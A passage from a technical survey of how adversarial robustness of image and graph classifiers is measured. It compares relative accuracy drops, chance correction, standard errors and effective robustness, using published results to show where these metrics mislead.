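R is 1 if the attack never lowers accuracy, and close to 0 if accuracy collapses as soon as any noise is allowed. To see how it relates to C, average C over the same interval:

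$$\frac1M\int_0^M C(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac1M\int_0^M\left(\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)}-1\right)d\varepsilon=R-1$$

R is therefore one plus the average relative change. That average is negative whenever the attack lowers accuracy, so adding one gives a score between 0 and 1.

Of the two invented models from the discussion of averages, model A had 95% clean accuracy and model B had 70%, and both averaged 50% between 0 and 8/255. Dividing average accuracy by clean accuracy gives R = 50/95 = 0.53 for A and 50/70 = 0.71 for B, so their average relative changes are −47% and −29%. The models tie on plain area, but B is well ahead on R.

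R can also be read as a distance. The area is the mean distance to a mistake, with misclassified pictures counted as zero, so dividing it by clean accuracy gives the mean for the pictures the model gets right. With distances capped at 8/255 as before, this mean is 4.2/255 for A and 5.7/255 for B. Although B makes more mistakes than A without an attack, its correct answers are harder to overturn on average.

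### Digits and objects

Kunhardt and colleagues used relative change in accuracy (R) to test whether networks that read digits are naturally more robust than networks that recognise objects. Comparing accuracy directly would have favoured the digit networks, because a ResNet-50 trained with the same method reached about 99% clean accuracy on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10.

They tested three designs: LeNet (a small early network), ResNet-50, and a network with a single hidden layer of 7,500 units. For each design they trained 20 networks on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10, using the same 20 sets of random starting parameters for both. They enlarged the MNIST digits to 32 × 32 pixels and gave them three colour channels so that the same designs could process both datasets. Both datasets have ten classes, so guessing would score 10%.

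They then attacked every network with FGSM at noise levels of 0, 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, and estimated the area with the trapezoid rule. These are the average values of R at the end of training:

| Design | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.097 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.572 | 0.139 |
| One hidden layer | 0.313 | 0.034 |

The MNIST networks also scored higher at every earlier stage of training that the researchers checked, except that the ResNet-50s showed no difference after the first pass through the data.

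The MNIST models would also have scored higher without dividing by clean accuracy. Multiplying R by clean accuracy gives the average accuracy over the interval, which is about 57% for the MNIST ResNet-50s and 11% for the CIFAR-10 ones. The MNIST average is about five times the CIFAR-10 average, and it is still about four times as large after dividing by clean accuracy. MNIST's higher clean accuracy therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

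To separate the effect of the task from that of the pictures, Kunhardt and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they blended each digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph in equal parts. They trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. For ResNet-50, R was 0.296 on the digit task and 0.084 on the object task, although both used the same kind of blended picture. Both scores were lower than those for the same tasks on the original pictures. They concluded that the task and the type of picture both affect robustness.

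The main weakness of these experiments is the attack. Kunhardt and colleagues chose FGSM because it took little compute and lowered accuracy enough in early trials. They argued that they didn't need PGD because they weren't proposing a defence, but they acknowledged that FGSM isn't considered strong and asked whether a stronger attack would make the differences larger. A stronger attack couldn't widen the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 by much, because the CIFAR-10 scores are already close to zero. It might well narrow the gap, since the MNIST scores have much further to fall.

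The range of noise levels also favours MNIST. A third of the interval is above 0.2, where most CIFAR-10 images are unrecognisable, whereas people can still read MNIST digits at 0.25. The results are good evidence that digit networks withstand FGSM better at equal noise levels, but weak evidence of how large the difference would be under the best attack.

### Graph networks

Some classifiers work on graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). A graph can represent a protein, for example, or research papers that cite each other. Guerranti and colleagues tested whether contrastive learning makes these classifiers more robust, as earlier studies had found for images. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels, typically by rewarding it for giving similar representations to different altered copies of the same item. A simple classifier then learns to assign labels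 from those representations.

The attacker had full knowledge and could add or remove up to 5% of a graph's edges. For three datasets in which the model classifies whole graphs, the table gives the relative drop in accuracy (higher is worse), averaged over 15 training runs.

| Model | Contrastive? | PROTEINS | NCI1 | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | no | 8.0% | 54.6% | 87.6% |
| GIN | no | 30.2% | 49.2% | 74.5% |
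| InfoGraph | yes | 50.8% | 78.1% | 68.9% |
| GraphCL | yes | 38.9% | 55.9% | 75.3% |
| AD-GCL | yes | 64.3% | 80.0% | 61.7% |

The three contrastive models did worst on PROTEINS and NCI1, but on DD the worst was GCN, an ordinary graph network. To combine the datasets, Guerranti and colleagues subtract GCN's relative drop from each model's and average the differences. By this measure AD-GCL's drop is 18.6 percentage points larger than GCN's, InfoGraph's is 15.9 points larger and GraphCL's is 6.7 points larger. (Their text says that a positive difference means the model outperforms GCN, but a larger drop is worse, and their own conclusion treats it that way.)

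Results were mixed on four more datasets, where the model classifies the nodes in one large graph. The contrastive model DGI did best on all four, with drops of 5% to 11%, but the other contrastive models were sometimes worse than GCN. Guerranti and colleagues concluded that contrastive learning gives graph networks no clear advantage in robustness.

Dividing by clean accuracy had little effect on the rankings within each dataset. On all three datasets in the table, the five models rank in the same order by accuracy under attack as by relative drop. On two of the other four datasets, the division swaps one pair of models. Dividing mattered more for averaging across datasets, where the models' clean accuracies ranged from about 52% to 83%.

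### Binarised networks

A binarised network restricts its weights and internal signals to +1 and −1, which saves memory and computation on small devices. Zhao and colleagues compared seven ways of binarising a ResNet-18 with the ordinary version, which uses 32-bit numbers. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 93.7% for the ordinary network and 90% to 92% for the binarised ones. On ImageNet the gap was much wider, with 69.3% for the ordinary network and 54% to 60% for the binarised ones, so comparing raw accuracy under attack would have favoured the ordinary network.

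They therefore calculated normalised accuracy for each attack and averaged it over several attacks to get a "robustness score". These are the scores, where higher is better:

| Dataset | Type of attack | Ordinary network | Seven binarised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Full knowledge | 32.2% | 6.1% to 20.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Queries that return scores | 27.9% | 24.1% to 32.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Queries that return only the class | 50.7% | 73.3% to 78.1% |
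| ImageNet | Full knowledge | 14.2% | 27.1% to 50.5% |
| ImageNet | Queries that return scores | 10.9% | 19.5% to 21.7% |
| ImageNet | Queries that return only the class | 64.4% | 73.1% to 77.6% |

Zhao and colleagues concluded that binarised networks are less robust than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 but more robust on ImageNet when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. They also concluded that binarised networks are more robust on both datasets under black-box attacks. This second claim is too broad, because five of the seven binarised networks scored below the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 when the attacker's queries returned scores.

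To explain the reversal when the attacker has full knowledge, the researchers built a ten-class version of ImageNet and varied the number of pictures per class. With 6,000, as in CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was more robust than the one binarised network they tested. With 1,200, roughly as in the full ImageNet, the binarised network was more robust. Changing the resolution didn't change which network was more robust.

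On ImageNet, when the attacker has full knowledge, the binarised networks do better than the ordinary one whether or not accuracy under attack is divided by clean accuracy. Multiplying the scores by clean accuracy gives an average accuracy under attack of about 10% for the ordinary network and at least 15% for every binarised one. But the result in the last row of the table does depend on this division. The ordinary network's average accuracy under attack was about 44.6% in that row, and five of the seven binarised networks were below that, at 41% to 44%. All seven have better normalised scores because their clean accuracies were lower.

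### Two baselines that are easy to confuse

The measures above compare a model under attack with the same model when nobody is attacking it. Mahmood and colleagues, who tested nine defences against attackers with substitute models, use a different baseline. Their "defense accuracy improvement" is

$$A=D-V$$

where D is the defended model's accuracy under an attack and V is an undefended model's accuracy under the same attack. Their tables call the results "relative accuracies", but A is a difference in percentage points, and clean accuracy doesn't appear in the formula.

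How large a gain counts as good depends on V, the undefended model's score. If V is about 40%, Mahmood and colleagues want a gain of at least 25 percentage points. If it is 85%, they consider 10 points good, and at 99% they ask only that the defence doesn't lower the score.

One of their results shows why the two baselines shouldn't be confused. BaRT applies a random series of transformations to each picture, and with ten transformations its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44 points below the undefended network's. Under a transfer attack that used the Carlini–Wagner method, its "improvement" over the undefended network was −40.5 points. The attack was nearly harmless, since the undefended network still scored 98.6%. BaRT scored so much lower mostly because it classified pictures poorly even without an attack, and comparing it with its own clean accuracy would have shown this.

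Bunzel uses yet another baseline, an undefended model without an attack, to measure what a defence costs in ordinary use. Applied to the ImageNet results for PubDef, where the undefended network scored 80% on clean pictures and 0% under attack, the three comparisons give:

| Baseline | Adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no attack | 42.5% relative drop | 20.6% relative drop |
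| Undefended model, under attack | 36.2 points higher | 62.3 points higher |
| Undefended model, no attack | 17.0 points lower | 1.5 points lower |

PubDef does better in every row. The first row shows how much of a model's accuracy the attack removes, the second how much the defence helps during an attack, and the third how much the defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Across RobustBench's four tables, the average drop in clean accuracy was between 3.5 and 17.5 points compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, and only two of 184 defended models had higher clean accuracy than their undefended counterparts. Bunzel reports this drop and robust accuracy separately because a defence can do well on one and badly on the other.

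## Where relative change in accuracy misleads

A model that falls from 90% to 45% under attack loses half its accuracy, while one that falls from 50% to 30% loses 40%. The second model is more robust by relative drop, although it is less accurate both with and without the attack. Researchers divide by clean accuracy so that a model doesn't seem robust just because it is accurate in general, but here the division favours the second model for its poor clean accuracy.

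### Worse with and without an attack

The second model has 56% of the first model's clean accuracy and 67% of the first model's accuracy under attack. It is less accurate in both conditions, but its relative drop is smaller because the gap between the models is proportionally smaller under attack.

In some published results, a model has a smaller relative drop than another model that is more accurate both with and without an attack. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ noise level of 8/255, using the MM5 attack, which is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack and gives similar results. The accuracy of one entry, which combines two networks, fell from 95.2% to 69.5%, a relative drop of 27.0%. The accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 labelled DDPM fell from 88.7% to 66.2%, a relative drop of 25.4%. Among the 20 models in the paper's main table, the DDPM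 network ranks sixth by robust accuracy but second by relative drop, ahead of four models that are more accurate in both conditions.

A designer could reduce the relative drop in accuracy by making a model worse. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 pictures correctly, and an attack reduces that to 45, a relative drop of 50%. If the designer makes the model misclassify 30 of the 45 vulnerable pictures from the start, its score falls from 60 to 45 under attack, a relative drop of only 25%. The model still classifies just 45 pictures correctly under attack.

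The best reply is that the ratio is meant to separate how much a model lost from how much it had to lose, not to pick a model for use. Sometimes this corrects a misleading comparison in percentage points. Li and colleagues also tested their models on changed pictures and unfamiliar attacks, and found that the more robust models lost more points, which they describe as diminishing returns. The top model in their table fell from 70.7% to 40.1%, a loss of about 31 points, and the bottom one fell from 43.3% to 25.0%, a loss of about 18. But these losses were 43% and 42% of the models' robust accuracy, so the difference in points comes almost entirely from their different starting levels.

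*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) also uses ratios fairly. Adversarially trained networks have lower clean accuracy, so we would expect them to do worse on other pictures too. Their accuracy on ImageNet-C, divided by their ordinary ImageNet accuracy, was about the same as for other networks. The equivalent ratio for ObjectNet, which shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from odd angles, was lower than for other networks, so lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain their poor results there.

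Dividing by clean accuracy doesn't make the result independent of it. *Robust Onion* (2026), which tests object detectors on degraded pictures, describes the ratio as "independent of absolute performance" but also reports that it rises linearly with accuracy. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' table, the five models with the lowest clean accuracy had relative drops of 37% to 48%, while the five with the highest had drops of 24% to 31%. Better training methods probably both raise clean accuracy and reduce the relative drop.

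### Classifiers that lose nothing

A program that labels every picture "cat" is right on 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes, whether or not anyone attacks it, so its relative drop in accuracy is zero, the best possible score.

*Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the ratio of accuracies as its robustness score but warns that it "masks the clean accuracy". It gives the example of an untrained model that answers at random, which would look completely robust to any common corruption. The researchers therefore compared two networks only if their clean accuracies were similar. This rule is safe, but it removes most of the reason for dividing by clean accuracy, because when two models have equal clean accuracy, the relative drop ranks them exactly as robust accuracy does.

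Some researchers accept that a constant classifier gets a perfect score. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) postulates that robustness and accuracy are separate objectives, so such a classifier is always maximally robust. This position is consistent if the goal is to measure how easily a model's answer changes. It is a weaker defence of the relative drop, which doesn't separate the two objectives because it depends on the correct labels and ignores changes from one wrong answer to another.

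The constant classifier is an extreme case, but a designer can reduce any model's relative drop by making it guess some of the time. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a classifier that follows a good model with probability p and otherwise guesses. The paper is about natural changes in the test pictures, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks if the evaluator scores each altered picture once. The model that falls from 90% to 45% has a relative drop of 50%. With ten classes, if it guesses half the time, it falls from 50% to 27.5%, a relative drop of 45%. If it guesses nine times out of ten, it falls from 18% to 13.5%, a relative drop of only 25%.

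### Subtracting chance level

A fall from 90% to 60% is a 33% loss with two classes or with ten. But guessing gives 50% with two equally common classes, so a two-class model at 60% is barely better than a coin toss, while a ten-class model at 60% is still far above its chance level of 10%. The usual correction subtracts the chance level c from both accuracies:

$$\frac{(\rho(0)-c)-(\rho(\varepsilon)-c)}{\rho(0)-c}=\frac{\rho(0)-\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)-c}$$

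The loss is then 30/40 = 75% with two classes and 30/80 = 37.5% with ten.

One way to justify subtracting chance accuracy before calculating relative change is to assume that a model classifies some inputs reliably and picks a class at random for the rest. A two-class model with 90% accuracy might classify 80% of inputs reliably and get half of the other 20% right by chance. At 60% accuracy, it would classify only 20% reliably, a loss of 75%.

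The correction also stops a model from improving its score by guessing. Mixing in guesses multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by p, so the model that falls from 90% to 45% has a corrected loss of 56.25% however often it guesses. The constant classifier's corrected loss is 0/0, which is undefined and so can't be mistaken for a perfect score.

An attack can push accuracy below chance level, and the corrected loss then exceeds 100%, so it can't be the share of above-chance accuracy that was lost. In Guerranti and colleagues' attacks on graph networks, GCN fell from 70.0% to 8.6% on DD, a two-class dataset with a chance level of 50%, which gives a corrected loss of 307%. AD-GCL fell from 76.7% to 29.2%, a corrected loss of 178%.

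A model that has lost all information about its input can only guess, and with two classes it gets about half the answers right. A model that gets 8.6% right has not lost all information, since reversing its answers would make 91.4% of them right. The attacker has steered the model to the wrong label, and lucky guesses are no safer from this than other correct answers.

Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to check that accuracy falls to the level of guessing under very large alterations. This is a minimum requirement for the attack, since an attacker with no limit can push accuracy to zero. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt and colleagues report that some of their CIFAR-10 accuracy curves rose again at large noise levels. They attribute this to saturated images, on which accuracy is likely to approach chance. Those curves had therefore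 probably fallen below chance before they rose.

The correction also gives inconsistent results when a defence fails completely. A fall from 90% to 0% becomes a loss of 225% with two classes and 112.5% with ten, although in both cases the attack made every correct answer wrong. Without the correction, both losses are 100%.

Kunhardt and colleagues warn that their own ratio would mislead if one dataset had two classes and the other ten. They suggest using d′, a measure from signal detection theory. If the model is thought of as an observer picking the strongest of several noisy signals, d′ is how far the right signal is above the others on average, in standard deviations. By this measure, the fall from 90% to 60% is a loss of about 80% with two classes and about 40% with ten, close to the results of subtracting chance. But d′ is negative below chance and goes to minus infinity as accuracy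 approaches zero, so it is no better suited to strong attacks.

Subtracting chance makes sense for random noise and ordinary corruption, which aren't designed to produce wrong answers. It is also reasonable for attacks if every model stays well above chance. But it can still make a worse model look better. In Li and colleagues' results, the corrected losses are 30.2% for the combined network and 28.6% for the DDPM network, even though the DDPM network is less accurate in both conditions.

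### Very low and very high accuracy

Suppose an undefended model has 1% accuracy under attack and a defence raises this to 5%. Accuracy rises by 4 percentage points, a relative gain of 400%. On 1,000 pictures, the defended model gets 50 right instead of 10, and the attacker still succeeds on the other 950. If the undefended model had scored 0%, as the one in the PubDef comparison did, the relative gain would be undefined.

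If the attack was strong, a fivefold increase in accuracy can be an encouraging sign in a new method, even one that isn't ready for use. But a few per cent of remaining accuracy could also mean that the attack stopped too early, so researchers should run it for longer before drawing that conclusion.

Near 100%, relative change in accuracy instead makes a loss look too small. A fall from 99% to 98% is a relative loss of about 1%, but it doubles the error rate. A machine that sorts a million letters a day would make 20,000 mistakes instead of 10,000. If every mistake does the same harm, the extra harm depends on the difference of one percentage point, and the doubling matters mainly to the people who have to deal with the mistakes.

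The odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, are equally sensitive at both ends of the accuracy scale. Going from 99% to 98% cuts the odds from 99 to 49, about the same proportional change as going from 50% to 33%. Going from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by 5.2. Odds are harder to interpret than percentages but useful for fitting trends across models with very different accuracies.

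### Averages and standard errors

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on one dataset and from 10% to 2% on another of the same size. The relative drops are 25% and 80%, which average 52.5%. But the model's mean accuracy falls from 45% to 31%, a relative drop of 31%. The first calculation gives each dataset equal weight and the second gives each correct answer equal weight, so the evaluator has to say which one they used.

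Guerranti and colleagues average the relative drops across datasets instead of calculating one relative drop from the average accuracies. The choice hardly matters for their three graph-classification datasets, because clean accuracies were all between 63% and 77%. For GCN, the two methods give average drops of 50.1% and 49.5%.

The paper reports GraphCL's relative drop on DD as 75.3%, but its mean accuracies, 68.85% and 15.74%, give 77.1%. The reported figure may be an average of the drops from the 15 training runs, but given how much the runs varied, that could explain only part of the difference. GraphCL's rank is the same with either figure. Readers can notice the discrepancy only because the paper prints both accuracies.

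Ratios also become unreliable when the denominator is small. Because the relative drop r is also the attack's success rate on the M pictures the model originally got right, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out, its standard error (the typical error from testing on a limited sample of pictures) is about

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{M}}$$

If the evaluator measures clean accuracy on one sample of N pictures and accuracy under attack on another sample of N, the errors in both accuracies contribute:

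$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)}\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho(0)}{N\rho(0)}+\frac{1-\rho(\varepsilon)}{N\rho(\varepsilon)}}$$

These are the standard errors, in percentage points, for a relative drop of 50% measured with N = 1,000:

| Clean accuracy | Pictures right before the attack | Same pictures | Separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 500 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
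| 10% | 100 | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| 2% | 20 | 11.2 | 19.2 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. With 2% clean accuracy and the same pictures, the interval would run from about 28% to 72%.

If Li and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, the misleading order of their two networks is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. Each relative drop would have a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the difference of 1.6 points between the two drops would be about two and a half times its own standard error.

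These formulas leave out differences between training runs, which can be larger than the variation they include. On DD, GCN's accuracy under attack averaged 8.6% over 15 runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. The formulas also leave out the possibility that the attack was weak, which adding test pictures cannot correct. Durgule adds that when few correctly classified pictures remain, measurements of an attack's progress can look smooth and stable even though the model has failed. Durgule avoided this problem by using only networks with clean accuracies of 84% to 92%.

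### What robust models give up before any attack

A relative drop uses the defended model's clean accuracy as its baseline, so it leaves out any accuracy lost by adding the defence. VanillaBench, which Bunzel published in July 2026, measures this loss by subtracting the accuracy of an undefended, or "vanilla", model from each defended model's clean accuracy.

The result depends on which undefended model is the baseline. Bunzel took the best result, the median and the median of the top ten from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results, both with and without models that used extra training data. Another baseline is the best undefended model up to the year in which the defended one appeared. The last is an undefended network of the same design or, where no published figure existed, a related design. The table shows how many percentage points lower the defended models' clean accuracy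 was on average:

| Dataset and noise level | Best undefended | Median undefended | Same or related design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On ImageNet, the loss in accuracy is almost twice as large when measured against the best undefended model as against the median one, because undefended models' accuracies range from 38.1% to 91.0%. Matching models by year gives nearly the same figures as using the best model overall, because the best results date from 2019 to 2022 and have not been beaten since.

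The comparison by design comes closest to isolating the effect of the defence, but 94 of its 184 matches use a related network. The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. Bunzel reports that the leading CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. Bunzel gives the same figure for the related network, a WideResNet-40-8, on CIFAR-10. An undefended WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-10 figure seems to have been used in the CIFAR-100 comparison by mistake. The 14.0-point figure for exact matches is more trustworthy, although it comes from only ten models.

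The most robust models lose less clean accuracy than the average defended model. On ImageNet, the ten most robust are on average 13.1 points below the best undefended model, compared with 17.9 for all 30. The gap has also narrowed over time. Mean clean accuracy was 62.6% for defended ImageNet models from 2019 and 77.4% for those from 2024, while the best undefended result rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%.

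A relative drop omits any accuracy a defended model lacks before an attack. The ImageNet leader's accuracy falls from 78.8% to 62.1% under attack, a relative drop of 21%. But even without an attack, its accuracy is 12.2 points below that of the best undefended model. An operator who rarely faces attacks would care more about those 12.2 points than about the 16.7 lost under attack.

### Effective robustness

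An evaluator can compare a model with a typical model of the same clean accuracy, instead of dividing by clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues developed this idea for natural changes in test pictures in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They consider one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the changed pictures, but they would call the first more robust because the second started with much higher accuracy.

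They tested 204 ImageNet models, 78 of which had ordinary training with no special measures for robustness. When they plotted those 78 models' accuracy on ImageNet against their accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test set, the points lay almost exactly on a line. Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

$$\text{effective robustness}=A_2-\beta(A_1),\qquad \operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=w\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+b$$

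Here A₁ is accuracy on the original test set, A₂ is accuracy on the changed one, and β(A₁) is the accuracy the line predicts. The logit of x is ln(x/(1 − x)). The evaluator chooses w and b to fit the ordinary models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) writes the baseline in this form.

Suppose the change in pictures halves the odds of a correct answer for ordinary models. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4, so its predicted odds are 2, which is an accuracy of 66.7%. For a model with 90% accuracy, the prediction is 81.8%. In Taori and colleagues' example, the first model scores 8.3 points above its prediction and the second scores 5.8 points below.

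A model can have positive effective robustness and still be worse than the one it replaces. In one test by Taori and colleagues, a model had to be right on every one of up to 20 similar frames from a video. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on this test than an ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues call the comparison with the ordinary model "relative robustness" and want both it and effective robustness to be positive. They measure relative robustness as a difference in percentage points, whereas *Robust Onion* uses the term for a ratio.

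*Accuracy on the Line* points out that guessing can also lift a model above the line. Take a ten-class model on the line, with accuracies of 90% and 81.8%. If it guesses at random half the time, these fall to 50% and 45.9%. The line predicts a second accuracy of 33.3% for a model whose first is 50%, so guessing gives this model an effective robustness of 12.6 points.

Using effective robustness for attacks would require a trend that predicts accuracy under attack from clean accuracy, and ordinary models don't provide a suitable one at the usual noise levels. *Accuracy on the Line* explains that they have little or no ℓ∞ robustness, whatever their clean accuracy. The predicted accuracy under attack would therefore be about zero for every model, and effective robustness would equal robust accuracy.

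Ordinary models might follow a trend at much smaller noise levels. Taori and colleagues ran PGD at 0.5/255 and 2/255, although for most models they could attack only a tenth of the images (*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, 2020, appendix). They tested whether resistance to attacks predicts effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and found almost no correlation (−0.05).

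Another option is to fit the trend to models that already have some robustness. Li and colleagues did this with 706 robust models, but they related robust accuracy on the original test set to robust accuracy on changed pictures or under unfamiliar attacks. We can use their trend to check whether a model's robustness carries over better than expected, but not to predict robust accuracy from clean accuracy.

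The relationship between clean and robust accuracy is much looser. Six models in their table have clean accuracies between 87.2% and 88.7%, but their robust accuracies range from 56.7% to 66.2%. The direction of the relationship can also vary. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), giving unaltered pictures more weight in training raised a WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. The same change raised both accuracies for a smaller ResNet-18.

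Training data would be a further complication. The 2023 paper on effective robustness fits one line to models trained on ImageNet and another to models trained on YFCC, a collection of photographs from the web. Bunzel reports that 26.5% of the defended models in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table used extra data. Those models might need a separate trend line.

A workable version for attacks would therefore need a public pool of networks trained on similar data with one standard form of adversarial training. The evaluator would have to test them all with the same attack, norm and noise level, and show how widely their results scatter around the fitted line. A new defence would then get credit only for accuracy under attack beyond what the standard training achieves at the same clean accuracy. The evaluator would still have to report the defence's actual accuracy.

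### What to print beside a relative figure

A relative drop can show what share of a model's correct answers an attack overturns. It is useful for comparing several attacks on one model, or for checking whether lower clean accuracy alone explains a poor result. It can also help compare tasks with the same number of classes, if the attacks are equally strong. It isn't enough to choose between two models, because the better choice depends on each model's accuracy with and without attack, and on how often attacks happen.

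A paper that reports a relative drop in accuracy has to state the noise level, because the drop for a single model can vary widely with it. With the lighter weighting of unaltered pictures, the WideResNet-28-10 from *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* has relative drops of 6% at 1/255, 12% at 2/255, 26% at 4/255 and 49% at 8/255.

An evaluator who reports a relative drop in accuracy must also report clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, because readers can't work these out from the relative drop alone. The evaluator should name the attack and the baseline, give the number of test images and the chance level, and explain how they calculated any average over datasets or training runs.

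A full entry for one of the WideResNet-28-10 networks in Li and colleagues' table would list ten classes, 92.4% clean accuracy, and 67.3% accuracy under MM5 at an ℓ∞ noise level of 8/255. The relative drop is 27.2%, with a standard error of about 0.5 points if the test used 10,000 images. The entry would also include the 96.0% clean accuracy that Bunzel lists for an undefended network of the same design, to show the 3.6-point difference that the relative drop leaves out.

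## Varying attacker knowledge and noise level together

At a noise level of zero, the model has the same clean accuracy against every attacker, and with unlimited noise any competent attacker can reduce accuracy to zero. The accuracy curves for a well-informed and a poorly informed attacker therefore start together, separate and eventually meet again. The effect of attacker knowledge depends on the noise level at which the evaluator compares the attackers. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) warns that single evaluations miss much of the risk, because robustness varies with both the type of attack and the noise level.

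### How the gap changes with the noise level

The effect of limited knowledge can be measured by how much more noise an attacker needs. Dong and colleagues ran BIM, the repeated version of FGSM, on CIFAR-10 networks both with full knowledge and as a transfer attack. Against an undefended network, the median smallest noise level that worked was 0.002 with full knowledge and 0.049 by transfer, roughly 25 times as much. Against a PGD-trained network, the figures were 0.030 and 0.055, a factor of less than two. Attackers who could send 20,000 queries and read the scores needed no more noise than those with full knowledge. Zhao and colleagues found that attackers who see only the predicted class need more noise.

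The gap between a fully informed attacker and an outsider can narrow sharply as the noise level rises. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, used seven attacks to create adversarial examples on an undefended ResNet-50 and tested them on three undefended ImageNet networks of other designs. The best attack fooled those three on 14.3% of pictures on average at 4/255 and on 71.9% at 16/255. On the ResNet-50 itself, it succeeded 96.4% of the time at 4/255 and 99.8% at 16/255. The fully informed attacker's success rate was already close to 100% at 4/255, so nearly all of the change came from the outsider's higher success rate.

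Wang and colleagues think large noise levels exaggerate transfer, because some attacks at 16/255 succeed by damaging the image enough to confuse any classifier. That is a good reason to use 4/255 when studying whether networks share weaknesses. But a wrong answer harms an operator just as much whatever caused it, so an operator should test any noise level a real attacker could use.

The substitute that works best at one noise level may also not work best at another. At 16/255, plain PGD computed on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks only 6.2% of the time, while PGD computed on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time. By contrast, Djilani and colleagues found that at 4/255, robust substitutes made attacks on an ordinary target much less successful. The two studies used different attacks and networks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

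Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, compared direct and transfer attacks at two noise levels. Their "retinal" model samples a picture more densely near a chosen point, as the eye does, and their "cortical" model processes crops of several sizes in separate branches. They attacked both with PGD on ten ImageNet classes, either directly or through a standard ResNet:

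| Model | ℓ∞ noise level | Accuracy, direct attack | Accuracy, transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal | 0.005 | 56.1% | 93.3% |
| Cortical | 0.005 | 54.9% | 88.7% |
| Retinal | 0.5 | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| Cortical | 0.5 | 0.0% | 26.2% |

The gap shrank from 37 to 18 points for the retinal model and from 34 to 26 points for the cortical model. At a noise level of 0.005 (about 1.3/255), both models appeared almost unaffected by the transfer attack.

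These accuracies are higher than ordinary robust accuracies because an attack counted as successful only if the model gave one particular wrong class a probability of at least 80%. Many other wrong answers therefore counted as correct. The direct and transfer figures at 0.005 also cover different sets of pictures. If the test set had ImageNet's usual 50 pictures per class, the reported decimals are possible only with 195 or 390 pictures for the transfer attack and 173 or 346 for the direct one. The narrowing is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

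Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, found that a partly informed attacker did worse than a fully informed one as the noise level rose. They attacked regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. A Bayesian regression model combines starting assumptions (the prior) with the training data to get a probability distribution over its coefficients. In their simplest test, the model had two inputs, and the attacker tried to move its average prediction for one case from −0.5 to 3. The partly informed attacker had a different prior and a different dataset from the same source. It did about as well as the fully informed attacker up to an ℓ2 noise level of 0.3, and much worse above that.

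The formula for the best attack suggests why. If β is the list of average coefficients, the best alteration of length ε points along β and moves the prediction by

$$\varepsilon\,\|\beta\|_2$$

An attacker whose direction is wrong by an angle θ moves the model's output by cos θ times as much as a fully informed attacker would, so an error of 10 degrees reduces the movement by only 1.5%. At low noise levels both attackers push as far as they can in nearly the same direction, so the exact coefficients hardly matter. At a noise level of about 0.3, the fully informed attacker could reach the target and stop there, but the other attacker misses it because they calculate where to stop from slightly wrong coefficients.

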